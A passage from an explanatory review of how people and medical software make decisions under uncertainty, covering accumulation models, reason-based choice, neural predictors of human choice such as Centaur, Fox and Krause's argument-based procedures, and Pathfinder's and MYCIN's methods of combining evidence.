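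E(t + 1) = E(t) + u(treat, s) − u(wait, s) + noise

where s is the disease she is imagining at moment t. When she imagines Hodgkin's disease, the total moves 0.50 towards treatment (0.90 − 0.40). When she imagines mononucleosis, it moves 0.05 towards waiting (0.95 − 1.00). If she imagines Hodgkin's a tenth of the time, the average movement, which is called the drift, is

0.1 × 0.50 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.005

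This equals the difference between the two expected utilities, 0.945 and 0.940. The patient roughly compares them by shifting her attention between the two diseases in proportion to their probabilities.

How well this works depends on the threshold. If she decides as soon as the total reaches 0.10 in either direction, and there is no noise, two thoughts of mononucleosis in a row are enough to make her wait. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. With a higher threshold, she would think for longer and choose treatment more often. The theory also explains why close choices take longer. A small drift takes more time to reach a threshold.

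The result also depends on attention. If the patient thinks about Hodgkin's disease a fifth of the time, although she knows its probability is only 0.1, the drift becomes 0.2 × 0.50 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06, twelve times as strong. Extra attention to an unlikely outcome has the same effect as an inflated weight in prospect theory. *Toward an attentional turn in research on risky choice* describes evidence for such a connection. People who spent less time inspecting the probabilities had more strongly curved weighting functions, and those who spent less time inspecting the prizes had more strongly curved value functions.

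Ian Krajbich and colleagues developed a related model in which it matters which option a person is looking at. While the person looks at option 1, the drift towards it is

d × (V₁ − θ × V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the options, d sets the speed, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of the option the person isn't looking at. When they look at option 2, θ shrinks V₁ instead. If both options are worth 10 and θ is 0.5, the total moves by 5d towards whichever one they are looking at.

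Fiedler and Glöckner found that people looked more at the gamble they were going to choose during the last third of a decision. Looking at a gamble may make people favour it, or people may look at what they already favour. Le Pelley and Newell (2026), in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, tested the first possibility by steering people's gaze in two experiments with 217 participants. When they steered it towards the risky option, people valued a guaranteed 100 points as much as a 50 percent chance of 266 points. When they steered it towards the safe option, the prize had to be 283 points. Looking therefore does affect choice, but here it changed the prize people needed by only about 6 percent.

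Accumulation models differ from the expected-utility formula more in how they reach a choice than in how they represent the information behind it. They still represent the value of each outcome as a quantity, and the running total is a quantity too. Only the representation of probability really changes. As in the sampling models, it can be just how often each disease comes to mind.

### Choosing by reasons

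People usually explain a choice by giving reasons, not by describing a running total. *Reason-Based Choice* (Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, 1993) argues that reasons also guide the choice itself. Its best-known example is an experiment about a custody dispute. One parent was average in income, health and working hours, and had a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. The other had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had an extremely active social life and minor health problems.

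When Shafir asked people which of two parents should get custody, 64 percent chose the second parent, but when he asked others which should be denied custody, 55 percent also chose the second parent. Awarding custody to one parent means denying it to the other, so the two figures should have added up to about 100 percent instead of 119. Shafir's explanation was that people look for reasons in a parent's favour when awarding custody and reasons against when denying it, and the second parent had more of both.

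The custody result has not held up. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, ran the custody problem again in 2018, and the two figures added up to less than 100 percent. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) gave 1,026 people all eight of Shafir's problems of this type. Two problems gave results like the original ones, two gave the opposite, and four showed no effect. The custody experiment is therefore poor evidence that people choose by reasons, though they may still do so.

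People's comments as they choose are more direct evidence. Pachur and colleagues cite a study by Eduard Brandstätter and Manuela Gussmack in which people talked about their thinking while choosing between gambles. They most often mentioned the reason that determines the choice under the priority heuristic. Yet Hilbig's participants responded strongly to features that the heuristic ignores. People can sincerely give one reason for a choice when several others also influenced it.

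### Firefighters

Outside the laboratory, people usually aren't given a list of options. The psychologist Gary Klein studied how experienced firefighters and other experts decide under pressure, and concluded that they rarely compared options. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) quotes his summary: "They did not generate probability and utility estimates for different courses of action."

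In Klein's account, a fire commander recognizes a situation as a familiar type, which brings a suitable action to mind. The commander then imagines carrying it out. If it seems likely to work, they do it, and if they foresee a problem, they adjust the plan or think of another. They consider one plan at a time and take the first that is good enough. This makes sense in a fire because by the time a commander finds the best plan, it may be too late to use it.

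Klein's evidence came largely from interviews about past incidents, and people may forget an option that they considered for a second and rejected. They may also be unaware of a fast comparison, like the one that Fiedler and Glöckner think people make between gambles. The interviews are better evidence that commanders didn't deliberately list and score their options, since commanders would probably remember doing that. But this finding may not apply to someone with less experience or more time, such as a patient with a week to decide about treatment.

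### Learning to predict choices from data

Most of these experiments used a few dozen problems, which researchers had often picked to make a point. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected choices on about 13,000 gamble problems and used roughly 10,000 of them to compare theories. They trained neural networks to predict the choices, first within the form of an existing theory and then with fewer restrictions. When they kept the form of prospect theory and let a network fit the curves, the network learned an S-shaped value curve much like Kahneman and Tversky's.

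The networks with fewer restrictions predicted better. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, report that these networks captured regularities that all 21 existing theories in the comparison had missed. In particular, the value people gave a prize depended on what else was on offer. This is a problem for any theory in which people work out a total for each gamble separately and then compare the totals, even if the numbers in those totals are distorted.

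Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in gambles and other tasks. They made it by further training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialized psychological models did, and it also predicted choices in some new tasks.

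Critics replied that this is weak evidence about how the mind works. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur provides no mechanism. They point out that older theories of cognition rule out some behaviour, such as remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could probably learn to predict even that if it were trained on made-up data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that similar outputs can't show that a system is humanlike, because a system that thinks and one that doesn't may produce the same outputs.

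A more specific worry was that Centaur might not be using the experiments at all. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu (2025) found in four experiments that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed almost everything except a person's earlier choices. A model could use those choices to predict well if, for instance, the person tends to repeat the same answer.

Oh and Gobet examined this in 14 smaller models that they trained on the same data. When they replaced the content of the problems and the feedback with generic placeholders, the models lost 76 percent of what they had learned and predicted worse than chance, so these models' predictions didn't depend on earlier choices alone. Models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters could predict the choices of new participants in familiar experiments as well as the 70-billion-parameter model. On 18 unfamiliar experiments the larger models did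 better, but only three of the 14 beat the best model not trained on human choices.

Oh and Gobet agree with the critics that such models explain nothing about how people choose. They recommend using the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and therefore how much a theory could improve. If the best network predicts 80 percent of choices and a simple theory predicts 78, there is little left to explain, at least in experiments like the ones used to train the network.

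Researchers can also use an opaque model to improve a readable one. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers revised a simple model of a task until it predicted almost as well as Centaur. Milena Rmus and colleagues (2025) had a language model write theories of behaviour as short computer programs, which matched or beat both Centaur and the best human-written theories. Such a program proposes a procedure, and researchers can test whether people follow it.

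### Does a good prediction reveal the procedure?

People using quite different procedures can make the same choices, like the doctor who calculates and the doctor who follows a rule. The priority heuristic predicted 96 percent of choices when most of the other features agreed with it, so a researcher who had used only those problems would have thought it almost perfect. Under decision field theory, a patient with a high enough threshold would nearly always choose the option with the higher expected utility, so she would appear to have calculated it.

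Fox and colleagues met this difficulty when they simulated people's decisions with rule-based, Bayesian and neural-network programs. The programs reproduced the behaviour about equally well, and people often differed from one another more than the programs did. Fox and colleagues suspect that many competing theories may be impossible to tell apart even in principle, and that what a person knows often matters more than the mechanism.

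That seems too pessimistic for the theories in this debate. Hilbig and Birnbaum could test the priority heuristic because it rules out certain patterns of choice, which they then found. The eye-tracking studies could count against step-by-step arithmetic for the same reason. A correct prediction is good evidence for a procedure when rival procedures predict something else. A model that could have learned to predict almost anything doesn't meet that condition, even if it is very accurate.

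## Decisions made from arguments for and against

Software can choose by weighing reasons, whether or not people do. John Fox and Paul Krause developed such software for doctors at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London. Their "symbolic decision procedures" use medical knowledge to build arguments for and against each option, then use the pattern of arguments to settle what to believe or do. The procedures don't require probabilities or utilities, but can use them when they are available.

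### Four complaints about expected utility

Fox and Krause (1992), in *Qualitative frameworks for decision support*, accept that expected-utility programs often perform well when the numbers are available. They make four complaints about using them in everyday medicine:

- Probabilities are hard to get. Medical authors usually call a symptom "typical" or "common" without giving a figure. Collecting figures can take years if some of the diseases are rare, and figures from one clinic may be wrong for another. Experts can estimate them instead, but their estimates may be biased.
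- Utilities are hard to get too, because treatments differ in several ways at once. A drug may be painless, cheap and easy to take at home, while surgery works more often.
- Doctors can't easily relate the numbers to their own understanding of a case, or see what would follow from choosing an option other than the top one.
- The calculation can start only after somebody has settled which decision to make and which options to compare.

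Pathfinder's builders got most of its probabilities from experts and its utilities from Nathwani, which partly answers the complaints that such numbers are hard to get. But it took a large project to cover the diseases of one kind of tissue, and the utilities came from only one person.

Fox and Krause also criticized the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s. Those programs could fail suddenly when a case fell outside their rules, and their designers had no general theory of what a decision is.

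### Claims, labels and grounds

In *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (1991), Fox and Krause write an argument as a triple:

(claim, label, grounds)

The claim might be that a patient has cancer. The grounds are the facts and general theories behind the argument, for instance that the patient is elderly and losing weight, and that cancer can cause weight loss. The label describes how the grounds affect the claim. "Supported" and "opposed" mean that the grounds count for or against the claim, and "confirmed" and "eliminated" mean that they prove it or rule it out.

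The program derives each argument by logical deduction. In ordinary logic, further proofs of a claim add nothing after the first, but here each new set of grounds is another reason to believe the claim. The program can also hold arguments for and against the same claim without contradicting itself, because it records only that there are grounds on both sides. It can also build arguments about other arguments. For example, a reason to think that the clinic's scales were faulty weakens the argument from weight loss.

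Four rules turn the arguments about a claim into a state of belief:

1. The claim is conceivable if no argument eliminates it.
2. It is possible if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it.
3. It is plausible if it is possible and no argument opposes it.
4. It is confirmed if it is conceivable and at least one argument confirms it.

Fox used some of these words differently in 2003, when he called a claim plausible if it fitted theory but had no direct evidence.

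The program can also rank the options by counting arguments. One simple score is

merit = number of supporting arguments / total number of arguments

### Fred Smith's stomach pain

Fox and Krause's main example is Fred Smith, a young patient who has stomach pain after meals and is losing weight. Gastric cancer or a gastric ulcer could explain his symptoms. His youth is an argument against both and for a duodenal ulcer, which is more common in young people, so the program adds that to the options. His normal appetite is an argument against cancer. An endoscopy, in which a doctor examines his stomach through a tube, then finds nothing wrong. Fox and Krause treat this result as definitive, and the program concludes that Fred has no organic disease and prescribes antacids.

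Applying the four rules at each stage gives these states of belief:

| | Symptoms | Age | Appetite | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric cancer | plausible | possible | possible | not conceivable |
| Gastric ulcer | plausible | possible | possible | not conceivable |
| Duodenal ulcer | not yet proposed | plausible | plausible | not conceivable |
| No organic disease | not yet proposed | not yet proposed | not yet proposed | confirmed |

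The reason each entry changed is easy to see, but the categories are coarse. Cancer is "possible" both before and after Fred reports a normal appetite, even though this makes it less likely. Counting arguments does show the difference. If pain and weight loss are separate arguments, the merit of cancer falls from 2/3 to 1/2, while that of a gastric ulcer stays at 2/3.

The coarseness matters more with the endoscopy. Suppose the test misses one cancer in twenty. Someone using probabilities would cut the odds of cancer to a twentieth of what they were. Under the four rules, the label "eliminated" removes cancer from consideration until somebody challenges the argument, while "opposed" would leave it "possible", as it was before the test.

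### When to decide, and between what

The statistician Dennis Lindley, quoted by Fox and colleagues, admitted that expected utility theory "can give no scientific advice" about when a decision is needed. Fox and Krause answer that a decision is needed when a goal has more than one possible solution. In Fred's case, the goal is to explain abnormal symptoms, and two diseases could explain them. If only one could, the program would accept it and move on to treatment.

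Once the program has classified the decision as a diagnosis, it can look up what kinds of knowledge are relevant and how to find options. One instruction for finding options is to propose any disease that could cause the symptoms. New information can add diseases to the list, as Fred's age did.

The program also needs a rule for when to stop gathering information. Fox and Krause think a high score isn't enough, because an early run of findings may favour the wrong option by chance. They suggest waiting until no missing information could change the ranking, or until one diagnosis explains all the symptoms. Sometimes a full diagnosis is unnecessary. Duodenal and gastric ulcers respond to the same drugs, so a doctor may not need to know which one a patient has. Pathfinder's builders similarly grouped 51 diseases into 26 classes when they measured Nathwani's utilities, putting diseases with the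 same treatment and outlook together.

Because waiting for every relevant test would be expensive, Fox and colleagues let someone decide without the missing information if getting it would cost more than a wrong decision. But this rule leaves out how likely the information is to help. Suppose a wrong decision would cost $1,000 and a test costs $100, so the rule does not allow skipping the test. If the test has only a 5 percent chance of correcting a wrong decision, it is worth $50, and someone who maximizes expected money should skip it.

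Pathfinder made this kind of calculation for each tissue feature that the pathologist had not yet examined. It calculated how much knowing the feature would improve the expected utility of the diagnosis, subtracted the cost of examining it, and recommended the feature with the largest net gain. It evaluated features one at a time, so it could miss two features that were useful only together. Expected utility can guide the search for information once somebody has listed the options and the possible findings.

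Getting a program to produce options of its own has proved difficult. Fox and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that programs running PROforma, the language that grew out of this work, could only retrieve options from a stored knowledge base. This limitation matters little in a field like lymph node disease, where experts can list nearly every diagnosis in advance, but it matters more when the best option is one nobody has thought of yet.

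### Diagnosis without numbers

Fox and Krause argue that a program can do without precise numbers. Their main evidence is a comparison that Fox, D. C. Barber and K. D. Bardhan published in 1980, using the records of about 400 patients who had been reliably diagnosed with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. One program calculated the probability of each condition by Bayes' rule. The other used rules such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then maybe cancer", and chose the condition with the highest ratio of arguments for to arguments against. Both were right about 70 percent of the time, but the program with rules used only half as much information about symptoms.

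O'Neil and Glowinski similarly reported in 1990 that a simple unweighted rule identified heart attack patients as well as a precise probability calculation did. This is partly to be expected, because when most of the findings point the same way, changing their weights seldom changes the conclusion.

In 1991, T. Chard simulated gynaecological diagnosis and found that a qualitative program differed from a probabilistic one only when the diagnosis was uncommon, with a prior probability of 3 percent or less. Chard concluded that the qualitative program would be at no disadvantage if its designers could make sure it picked up the rarer conditions.

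That is a demanding condition, because a rare disease may be worth treating. Suppose treatment raises a patient's utility by 0.50 if she has the disease and lowers it by 0.01 if she doesn't. She should accept treatment whenever the probability of disease is above 0.01/0.51, or about 2 percent. A program that overlooks diseases with a 3 percent probability would give her the wrong advice. Diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure this harm, since it counts a missed cancer and a needless course of antibiotics as one error each. Two programs that are right 70 percent of the time could therefore differ greatly in how many patients they harm.

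### PROforma in the breast clinic

A program written in PROforma is a network of tasks, such as collecting data, making a decision or carrying out a treatment plan. According to Fox and colleagues, the British telephone helpline NHS Direct used a service built with PROforma to direct callers to suitable care.

Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, tested a PROforma program for clinics that assess women with possible breast cancer. The program contained 125 arguments and facts from published guidelines. It covered four decisions for each patient: her genetic risk, which scans to order, what kind of biopsy to do, and what to do next. It marked recommended options with green ticks and the others with red crosses. Doctors could read the reasons for and against each option, follow links to the evidence, and overrule the program.

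Twenty-four breast clinicians each worked through five simulated patients with this advice and five without it. An expert panel then compared their decisions with the guidelines:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients handled | 120 | 120 |
| At least one departure from the guidelines | 60 | 16 |
| A departure that could have harmed the patient | 16 | 1 |

The potentially harmful errors included failing to take a biopsy of a lump because the scans looked normal.

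These differences are large, but they don't show that the arguments caused them. The program's advice matched the panel's on every decision in the test cases, so a clinician who followed the ticks without reading the reasons would have made no errors. The trial also compared the program's advice with no advice, rather than with advice from an expected-utility program. Researchers could test the effect of the arguments by showing every clinician the same ticks, with arguments for some clinicians and probabilities and utilities for others.

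Later systems support groups of specialists. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* describes MATE, a program on trial at the Royal Free hospital in London that gives breast cancer teams suggestions about individual patients at their meetings. *Linked Argumentation Graphs for Multidisciplinary Decision Support* (2023) connects the arguments of several specialists in one network, with standard patterns for collaboration, negotiation and persuasion.

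### Why Pathfinder's builders returned to probability

Heckerman and colleagues abandoned the first version of Pathfinder, a rule-based program, partly because it ignored how uncertain the links between findings and diseases were. It also asked questions in a fixed order, and Nathwani was frustrated that many of them did not help distinguish between the diseases still under consideration. Fox and Krause's procedure avoids this second fault because it looks for information relevant to the current options. Pathfinder's early failure is therefore stronger evidence against simple rule-based programs than against Fox and Krause's procedure.

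The team also considered fuzzy decision theory, which is designed for vague terms such as "large". But the experts didn't agree on what their vague terms meant. Sternberg-Reed cells, for example, are a sign of Hodgkin's disease. One expert called them "rare" if there were one to five in any 4-square-centimetre section of a lymph node, and another if there were one to ten. Under a rule that begins "if these cells are rare", a section with seven cells would produce an argument by the second expert's definition but not by the first's. Four experts then agreed on exact definitions for most of the terms, and Nathwani decided the rest. A program that uses arguments could adopt the same definitions, so the disagreement is a reason to define terms carefully but not to prefer probabilities.

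The second version of Pathfinder combined evidence using a simplified form of Dempster–Shafer theory, in which each finding gives a disease a degree of support. The team later switched the program to "simple Bayes," which applies Bayes' rule as if findings were independent of one another in patients with the same disease. They did not tell Nathwani about the change, but after a few cases he asked what they had done to the program and called it "fantastic."

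Heckerman (1990), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, followed this up with a formal test on 24 difficult cases. All the methods used the same probabilities from Nathwani. He rated their conclusions from 0 to 10, and Heckerman used his utilities to work out how much extra risk each method's diagnoses would impose, compared with the best diagnoses by Nathwani's own judgement:

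| | Average rating | Extra risk, in micromorts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood method | 7.33 | 831 |
| Simplified Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 10,587 |

The odds-likelihood method served as a proxy for certainty factors, a popular way of attaching numbers to rules. Simple Bayes received higher ratings, though the evidence for a real difference was fairly weak, and the two methods carried equal risk. The Dempster–Shafer scheme was clearly worse, adding about a 1 percent chance of death.

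The scheme failed for reasons that are easy to reproduce. It calculated belief in a disease as

belief = 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where each e is the probability of the disease given one finding alone. Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.3 to begin with, and ten findings reveal nothing about it. Each e is then 0.3, and the belief is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 0.97, before the program rescales its beliefs to add up to 1. A finding that rules the disease out has an e of 0, which leaves the belief unchanged. Fox and Krause's rules make neither mistake, because an irrelevant finding produces no argument and a decisive one can eliminate the disease.

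Heckerman called the scheme naive and described its designers, himself included, as novices, so its score is weak evidence about better versions of the theory. Nathwani also supplied the probabilities, the utilities and the standard of comparison, so the test measured agreement with one expert. Still, the test shows that the method of combining evidence can matter a great deal even when the inputs are the same.

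### The assumptions inside a certainty factor

Certainty factors came from MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections and meningitis. An expert gave each rule a number from −1 to 1 for how much its condition should change belief in its conclusion. If two rules with positive factors a and b support the same conclusion, their combined factor is

a + b − a × b

so two rules with factors of 0.7 give 0.91. MYCIN's designers were looking for an alternative to simple Bayes, partly because its assumption of independence seemed unrealistic.

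Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* showed that certainty factors also rely on independence. We can read a positive certainty factor as 1 − 1/L, where L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely a finding is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A factor of 0.7 then corresponds to a ratio of 3.33. Multiplying two such ratios gives 11.1, which converts back to a factor of 0.91, the same answer as MYCIN's formula. But multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the findings are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

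Simple Bayes needs findings to be independent only within each disease, so with three or more diseases the certainty-factor model assumes more than simple Bayes, the method it was meant to improve on. In Heckerman's example, three diseases start out equally likely, and each of many findings has a probability of 0.8 under the first disease, 0.6 under the second and 0.2 under the third. After ten such findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 95 percent, but the odds-likelihood method gives it only 57 percent. Each finding is slightly more likely under the second disease (0.6) than on average under the other two (0.5), so the odds-likelihood method also raises the second disease's probability with each finding. Counting arguments does even worse, producing a tie because all ten findings support both the first and second diseases.

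*Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* found a further problem with the original definition, in which a positive certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that a finding removes. That share depends on how probable the hypothesis already is, so a rule cannot have one fixed certainty factor. For example, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.5, which removes 44 percent of the doubt. If other, independent evidence has already raised the probability to 0.5, the same finding raises it to 0.9 and removes 80 percent.

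The underlying difficulty is that certainty factors treat rules as modular, meaning that a rule has the same effect however we learned that its condition holds and whatever else we know. Modularity works in logic. If two lines are parallel they never meet, no matter how we found out that they are parallel. Heckerman and colleagues show how it fails with uncertain evidence, using the rule

if peritonitis, then appendicitis (0.7)

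Peritonitis is an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. Suppose the patient also has vaginal bleeding. Appendicitis becomes less likely, because the bleeding makes a ruptured ectopic pregnancy more likely, and that would explain the peritonitis. The rule instead raises the chance of appendicitis, because a ruptured pregnancy makes peritonitis more likely. Suppose these are the only two possible causes of the peritonitis and appendicitis was at first twice as likely, so its probability was 2/3. If bleeding is ten times as common with a ruptured pregnancy as with appendicitis, the odds of appendicitis to pregnancy change from 2:1 to 2:10, and the probability of appendicitis falls to 1/6. People reasoned in the same way about Harry's sneeze when the barking dog explained the paw prints.

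A chain of Fox and Krause's arguments could go wrong in the same way as MYCIN's rules, producing an argument for appendicitis from the bleeding. Their procedure allows a correcting argument, such as that peritonitis is weak evidence of appendicitis when something else explains it. But someone has to think of that argument and add it, whereas a probabilistic model that includes both causes adjusts automatically.

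Heckerman and colleagues raise another objection to certainty factors, one that largely does not apply to arguments without numbers. Experts find it easier to judge how often a disease causes a finding than how strongly a finding suggests a disease, and rules like MYCIN's require the harder judgement. An argument labelled "supported" requires them to judge only whether the finding makes the disease more likely, which it does whenever the disease makes the finding more likely. For example, if cancer makes weight loss more likely, then weight loss makes cancer more likely.

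### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose there is one argument for a disease and one against, so the disease's merit is 1/2. The argument for it is that a lymph node contains a lot of dead tissue in many places. If a programmer splits this into two arguments, one about the amount of dead tissue and one about its location, the merit rises to 2/3 although the evidence hasn't changed. For this reason, Pathfinder's builders combined the two observations into a single feature.

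Simple Bayes can also count the same evidence twice. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a disease's probability from 0.1 to 0.31, but counting the finding twice raises it to 0.64. In Heckerman's test, Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood method in five of the 24 cases, apparently because simple Bayes had counted related findings as separate evidence and produced overconfident diagnoses. Using probabilities prevents this mistake only if the model also represents how the findings depend on one another. A later version of Pathfinder represented these dependencies, and its diagnoses were at least as accurate as Nathwani's.

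The rules for "conceivable", "possible", "plausible" and "confirmed" depend only on whether there is at least one argument of a given kind, so double counting does not affect them. But this also means that one weak argument against a claim lowers it from "plausible" to "possible", however much strong evidence supports the claim.

Counting arguments is also awkward when they are about what to do. Fox and colleagues simulated a dialogue between two programs about treating an elderly heart attack patient, in an example they did not intend to be medically realistic. Aspirin and clopidogrel would both relieve her pain, prevent clotting and be easy to obtain, but aspirin was also cheap, so the cardiology program ranked it higher. The drug-safety program found that the patient had gastritis, which aspirin makes worse, and both programs then ranked clopidogrel higher.

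If we count each of these points as one argument, aspirin has four for and one against, while clopidogrel has three for and none against. Clopidogrel has the higher proportion of supporting arguments, 1 compared with 0.8. But under what Fox and colleagues call the Bentham rule, we subtract the number of arguments against from the number for. Both drugs then score three, because aspirin's low price offsets its damage to the stomach.

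### Ranking reasons by importance

Other researchers avoid this by ranking the arguments. In *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (2009), Leila Amgoud and Henri Prade give priorities to the goals a person wants to achieve and the outcomes she wants to avoid. Their method first determines which arguments withstand objections, then uses those arguments to compare the options. It can consider only the arguments in favour, only those against, or both. If avoiding harm to the stomach has a higher priority than saving money, the patient can choose clopidogrel without putting a number on either.

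Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner proposed a related model in *Arguing for Decisions* (1996). Its rules represent high probabilities, and more important goals take strict priority over less important ones. They offered it as an alternative to decision theory for decisions that people find easy to explain, not as a replacement.

There is some evidence that people rank reasons in this way. In *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons* (2008), Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues compared eight rules with the choices of 62 people in 33 situations. The rule that best matched their choices starts with the most important reasons and subtracts the number against each option from the number in favour. Less important reasons count only if the options tie. But the researchers supplied the reasons, so the result doesn't show that people would organize an ordinary decision this way themselves.

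Like the priority heuristic, strict priority can lead the patient who may have Hodgkin's disease to a poor choice. If preventing an early death is her most important reason, she will accept treatment however unlikely the disease is. She could avoid this by ignoring unlikely possibilities, but if she ignores a 10 percent chance of Hodgkin's, she will assume that she has mononucleosis and wait, which is also the wrong choice given the utilities in the original table.

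People often reason from beliefs of which they are not certain. Someone who believes that a shop is open today and closed tomorrow will go today, without considering the small chance of being wrong. Hanti Lin's *Foundations of Everyday Practical Reasoning* (2013) develops a theory of such decisions in parallel with Savage's, and investigates when they agree with expected utility. For a choice between two options, the calculation behind the patient's threshold of 1/11 gives a general condition. Let q be the probability of the possibility that the person ignores, G what she would gain by preparing for it if it is real, and C what preparing would cost her if it isn't. Ignoring it leads to the right choice if

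q × G < (1 − q) × C

The shopper can ignore the chance that the shop will be open tomorrow, because considering it could only gain her a more convenient trip, while a mistake would leave her without food. The patient can safely ignore Hodgkin's disease only if its probability is below her threshold. To know whether she can reason without numbers, the patient needs at least a rough idea of the same three numbers she would use to calculate.

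## Explaining calculated advice to the people who use it

A program can store a patient's probabilities and utilities, do the arithmetic, and explain the result in words. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, say that an analyst who only lists expected utilities and tells the client to pick the highest is unlikely to be effective. Clients want to know why one option beats another and which assumptions matter most. In 1981, Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe identified the ability to explain as a key to whether users would accept an expert system. Every explanation leaves something out, though, and may omit the factor that decides the case.

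### Questions that confused pathologists

Early versions of Pathfinder used information theory to choose which tissue feature to ask about next, recommending the one that would, on average, most reduce uncertainty about which of some 60 diseases the patient had. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) reports that users found this behaviour confusing. The program worked with the finest distinctions it had, whereas pathologists thought about groups of similar diseases and liked to work through subproblems in a particular order.

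An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose a patient has mononucleosis with probability 0.7, another benign disease with probability 0.1, or one of two cancers with probability 0.1 each, and any yes-or-no question gets a reliable answer. The most informative question is whether she has mononucleosis, which yields 0.88 bits of information (one bit is what you learn from a fair coin toss). Asking whether the disease is benign or malignant yields only 0.72 bits. But a pathologist who wants to rule out cancer first will find the mononucleosis question odd, because a "no" would still leave one benign disease and two cancers possible.

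Heckerman and colleagues asked several pathologists how they divided up a diagnosis and found that they used different hierarchies. Pathfinder therefore let each user choose how to group the diseases. It could present the evidence for and against classes such as inflammatory, infectious and malignant diseases. Since Pathfinder assumes that a patient has only one of the diseases, the probability of a group is the sum of its members' probabilities. The program can look for a feature that separates the groups, then turn to finer distinctions once only one group is left. Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues describe this in *Heuristic Abstraction in the Decision-Theoretic Pathfinder System* as combining the calculation with strategies that physicians already know.

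Grouping can require extra questions. In the example, always asking the most informative question identifies the disease after 1.5 questions on average, while asking about malignancy first always takes two. Heckerman and colleagues don't report how many extra questions grouping required in practice, but the number was probably often small for this grouping. In their informal study of how much the utilities mattered, the program often recommended similar features when it used a crude scale that gave 1 to any diagnosis that was right about whether the disease was benign or malignant, and 0 to any other.

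Asking about cancer first also has a benefit that a count of bits doesn't measure. According to Heckerman and colleagues, a patient with Hodgkin's disease has a 90 percent chance of a cure if treatment starts at once, but perhaps less than 20 percent if it starts only when major symptoms appear.

Pathfinder justified its questions with a bar chart. In one case, a pathologist had reported that follicles, which are round clusters of cells, filled more than 90 percent of the tissue section, lay back to back and showed prominent polarity. The program recommended looking for monocytoid cells. Its chart had one bar for each possible finding, showing how far that finding would shift the balance between the two leading diagnoses, early AIDS and a benign overgrowth of follicles. Absence of the cells would slightly favour the benign disease. Cells that were present or prominent would strongly favour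 AIDS, and cells that ran together would not change the balance. The chart also showed that the cost of looking was negligible. The pathologist found prominent monocytoid cells, which left early AIDS as the only diagnosis.

Such a chart makes it easy to see that the feature helps tell two diseases apart, but it leaves out much of the expected-utility calculation behind the recommendation. A feature with one very long bar could still be nearly worthless if the pathologist rarely sees the finding that bar represents, or if both diseases need the same treatment.

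### A ledger of evidence

Some programs explain a probability by listing how much each finding contributed to it. This contribution, called the finding's weight, is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The weights of independent findings add up, as Charles Peirce pointed out in 1878. Henrion and colleagues describe medical programs that display the weights on a ledger sheet, with evidence for a disease in one column and evidence against it in another.

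Suppose Hodgkin's disease and mononucleosis are the only possibilities, and the odds of Hodgkin's were 1 to 36 before the pathologist looked at the tissue. With logarithms to base 2, one point doubles the odds:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting odds of 1 to 36 | −5.17 |
| Suspicious cells, eight times as likely with Hodgkin's | +3.00 |
| A second finding, half as likely with Hodgkin's | −1.00 |
| Total | −3.17 |

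A total of −3.17 means odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.1. Treatment is the better choice when the odds are above 1 to 10, which is −3.32 points. The patient can see that the total is only 0.15 points above the threshold, and that one more weak finding against Hodgkin's would reverse the advice. This resembles weighing arguments for and against, with a number for the strength of each.

The ledger is exact only if the findings are independent given the disease. Heckerman and colleagues tested what that assumption cost Pathfinder. A community pathologist entered the features of 53 cases into two versions of the program, one that treated findings as independent and one that represented how they depend on each other. The researchers scored both versions by Nathwani's ratings and utilities, as in Heckerman's test of three inference methods:

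| | Average rating | Extra risk, in micromorts |
|---|---|---|
| Findings independent | 7.99 | 340 |
| Dependencies included | 8.94 | 16 |

At Nathwani's rate of $20 per micromort, the more accurate version is worth about $6,000 to each patient. The evidence for that figure is moderate because the risks varied widely from case to case. The less accurate version is easier to explain. A program can still produce a ledger for the more accurate one by calculating each finding's weight given the findings listed above it, but then the weights depend on the order of the list.

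### Why treatment beats waiting

A ledger explains a belief, but the patient also needs to know why that belief favours treatment. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, describe a program that compares two options in a decision tree and explains the difference without any numbers or formulas. It has three steps:

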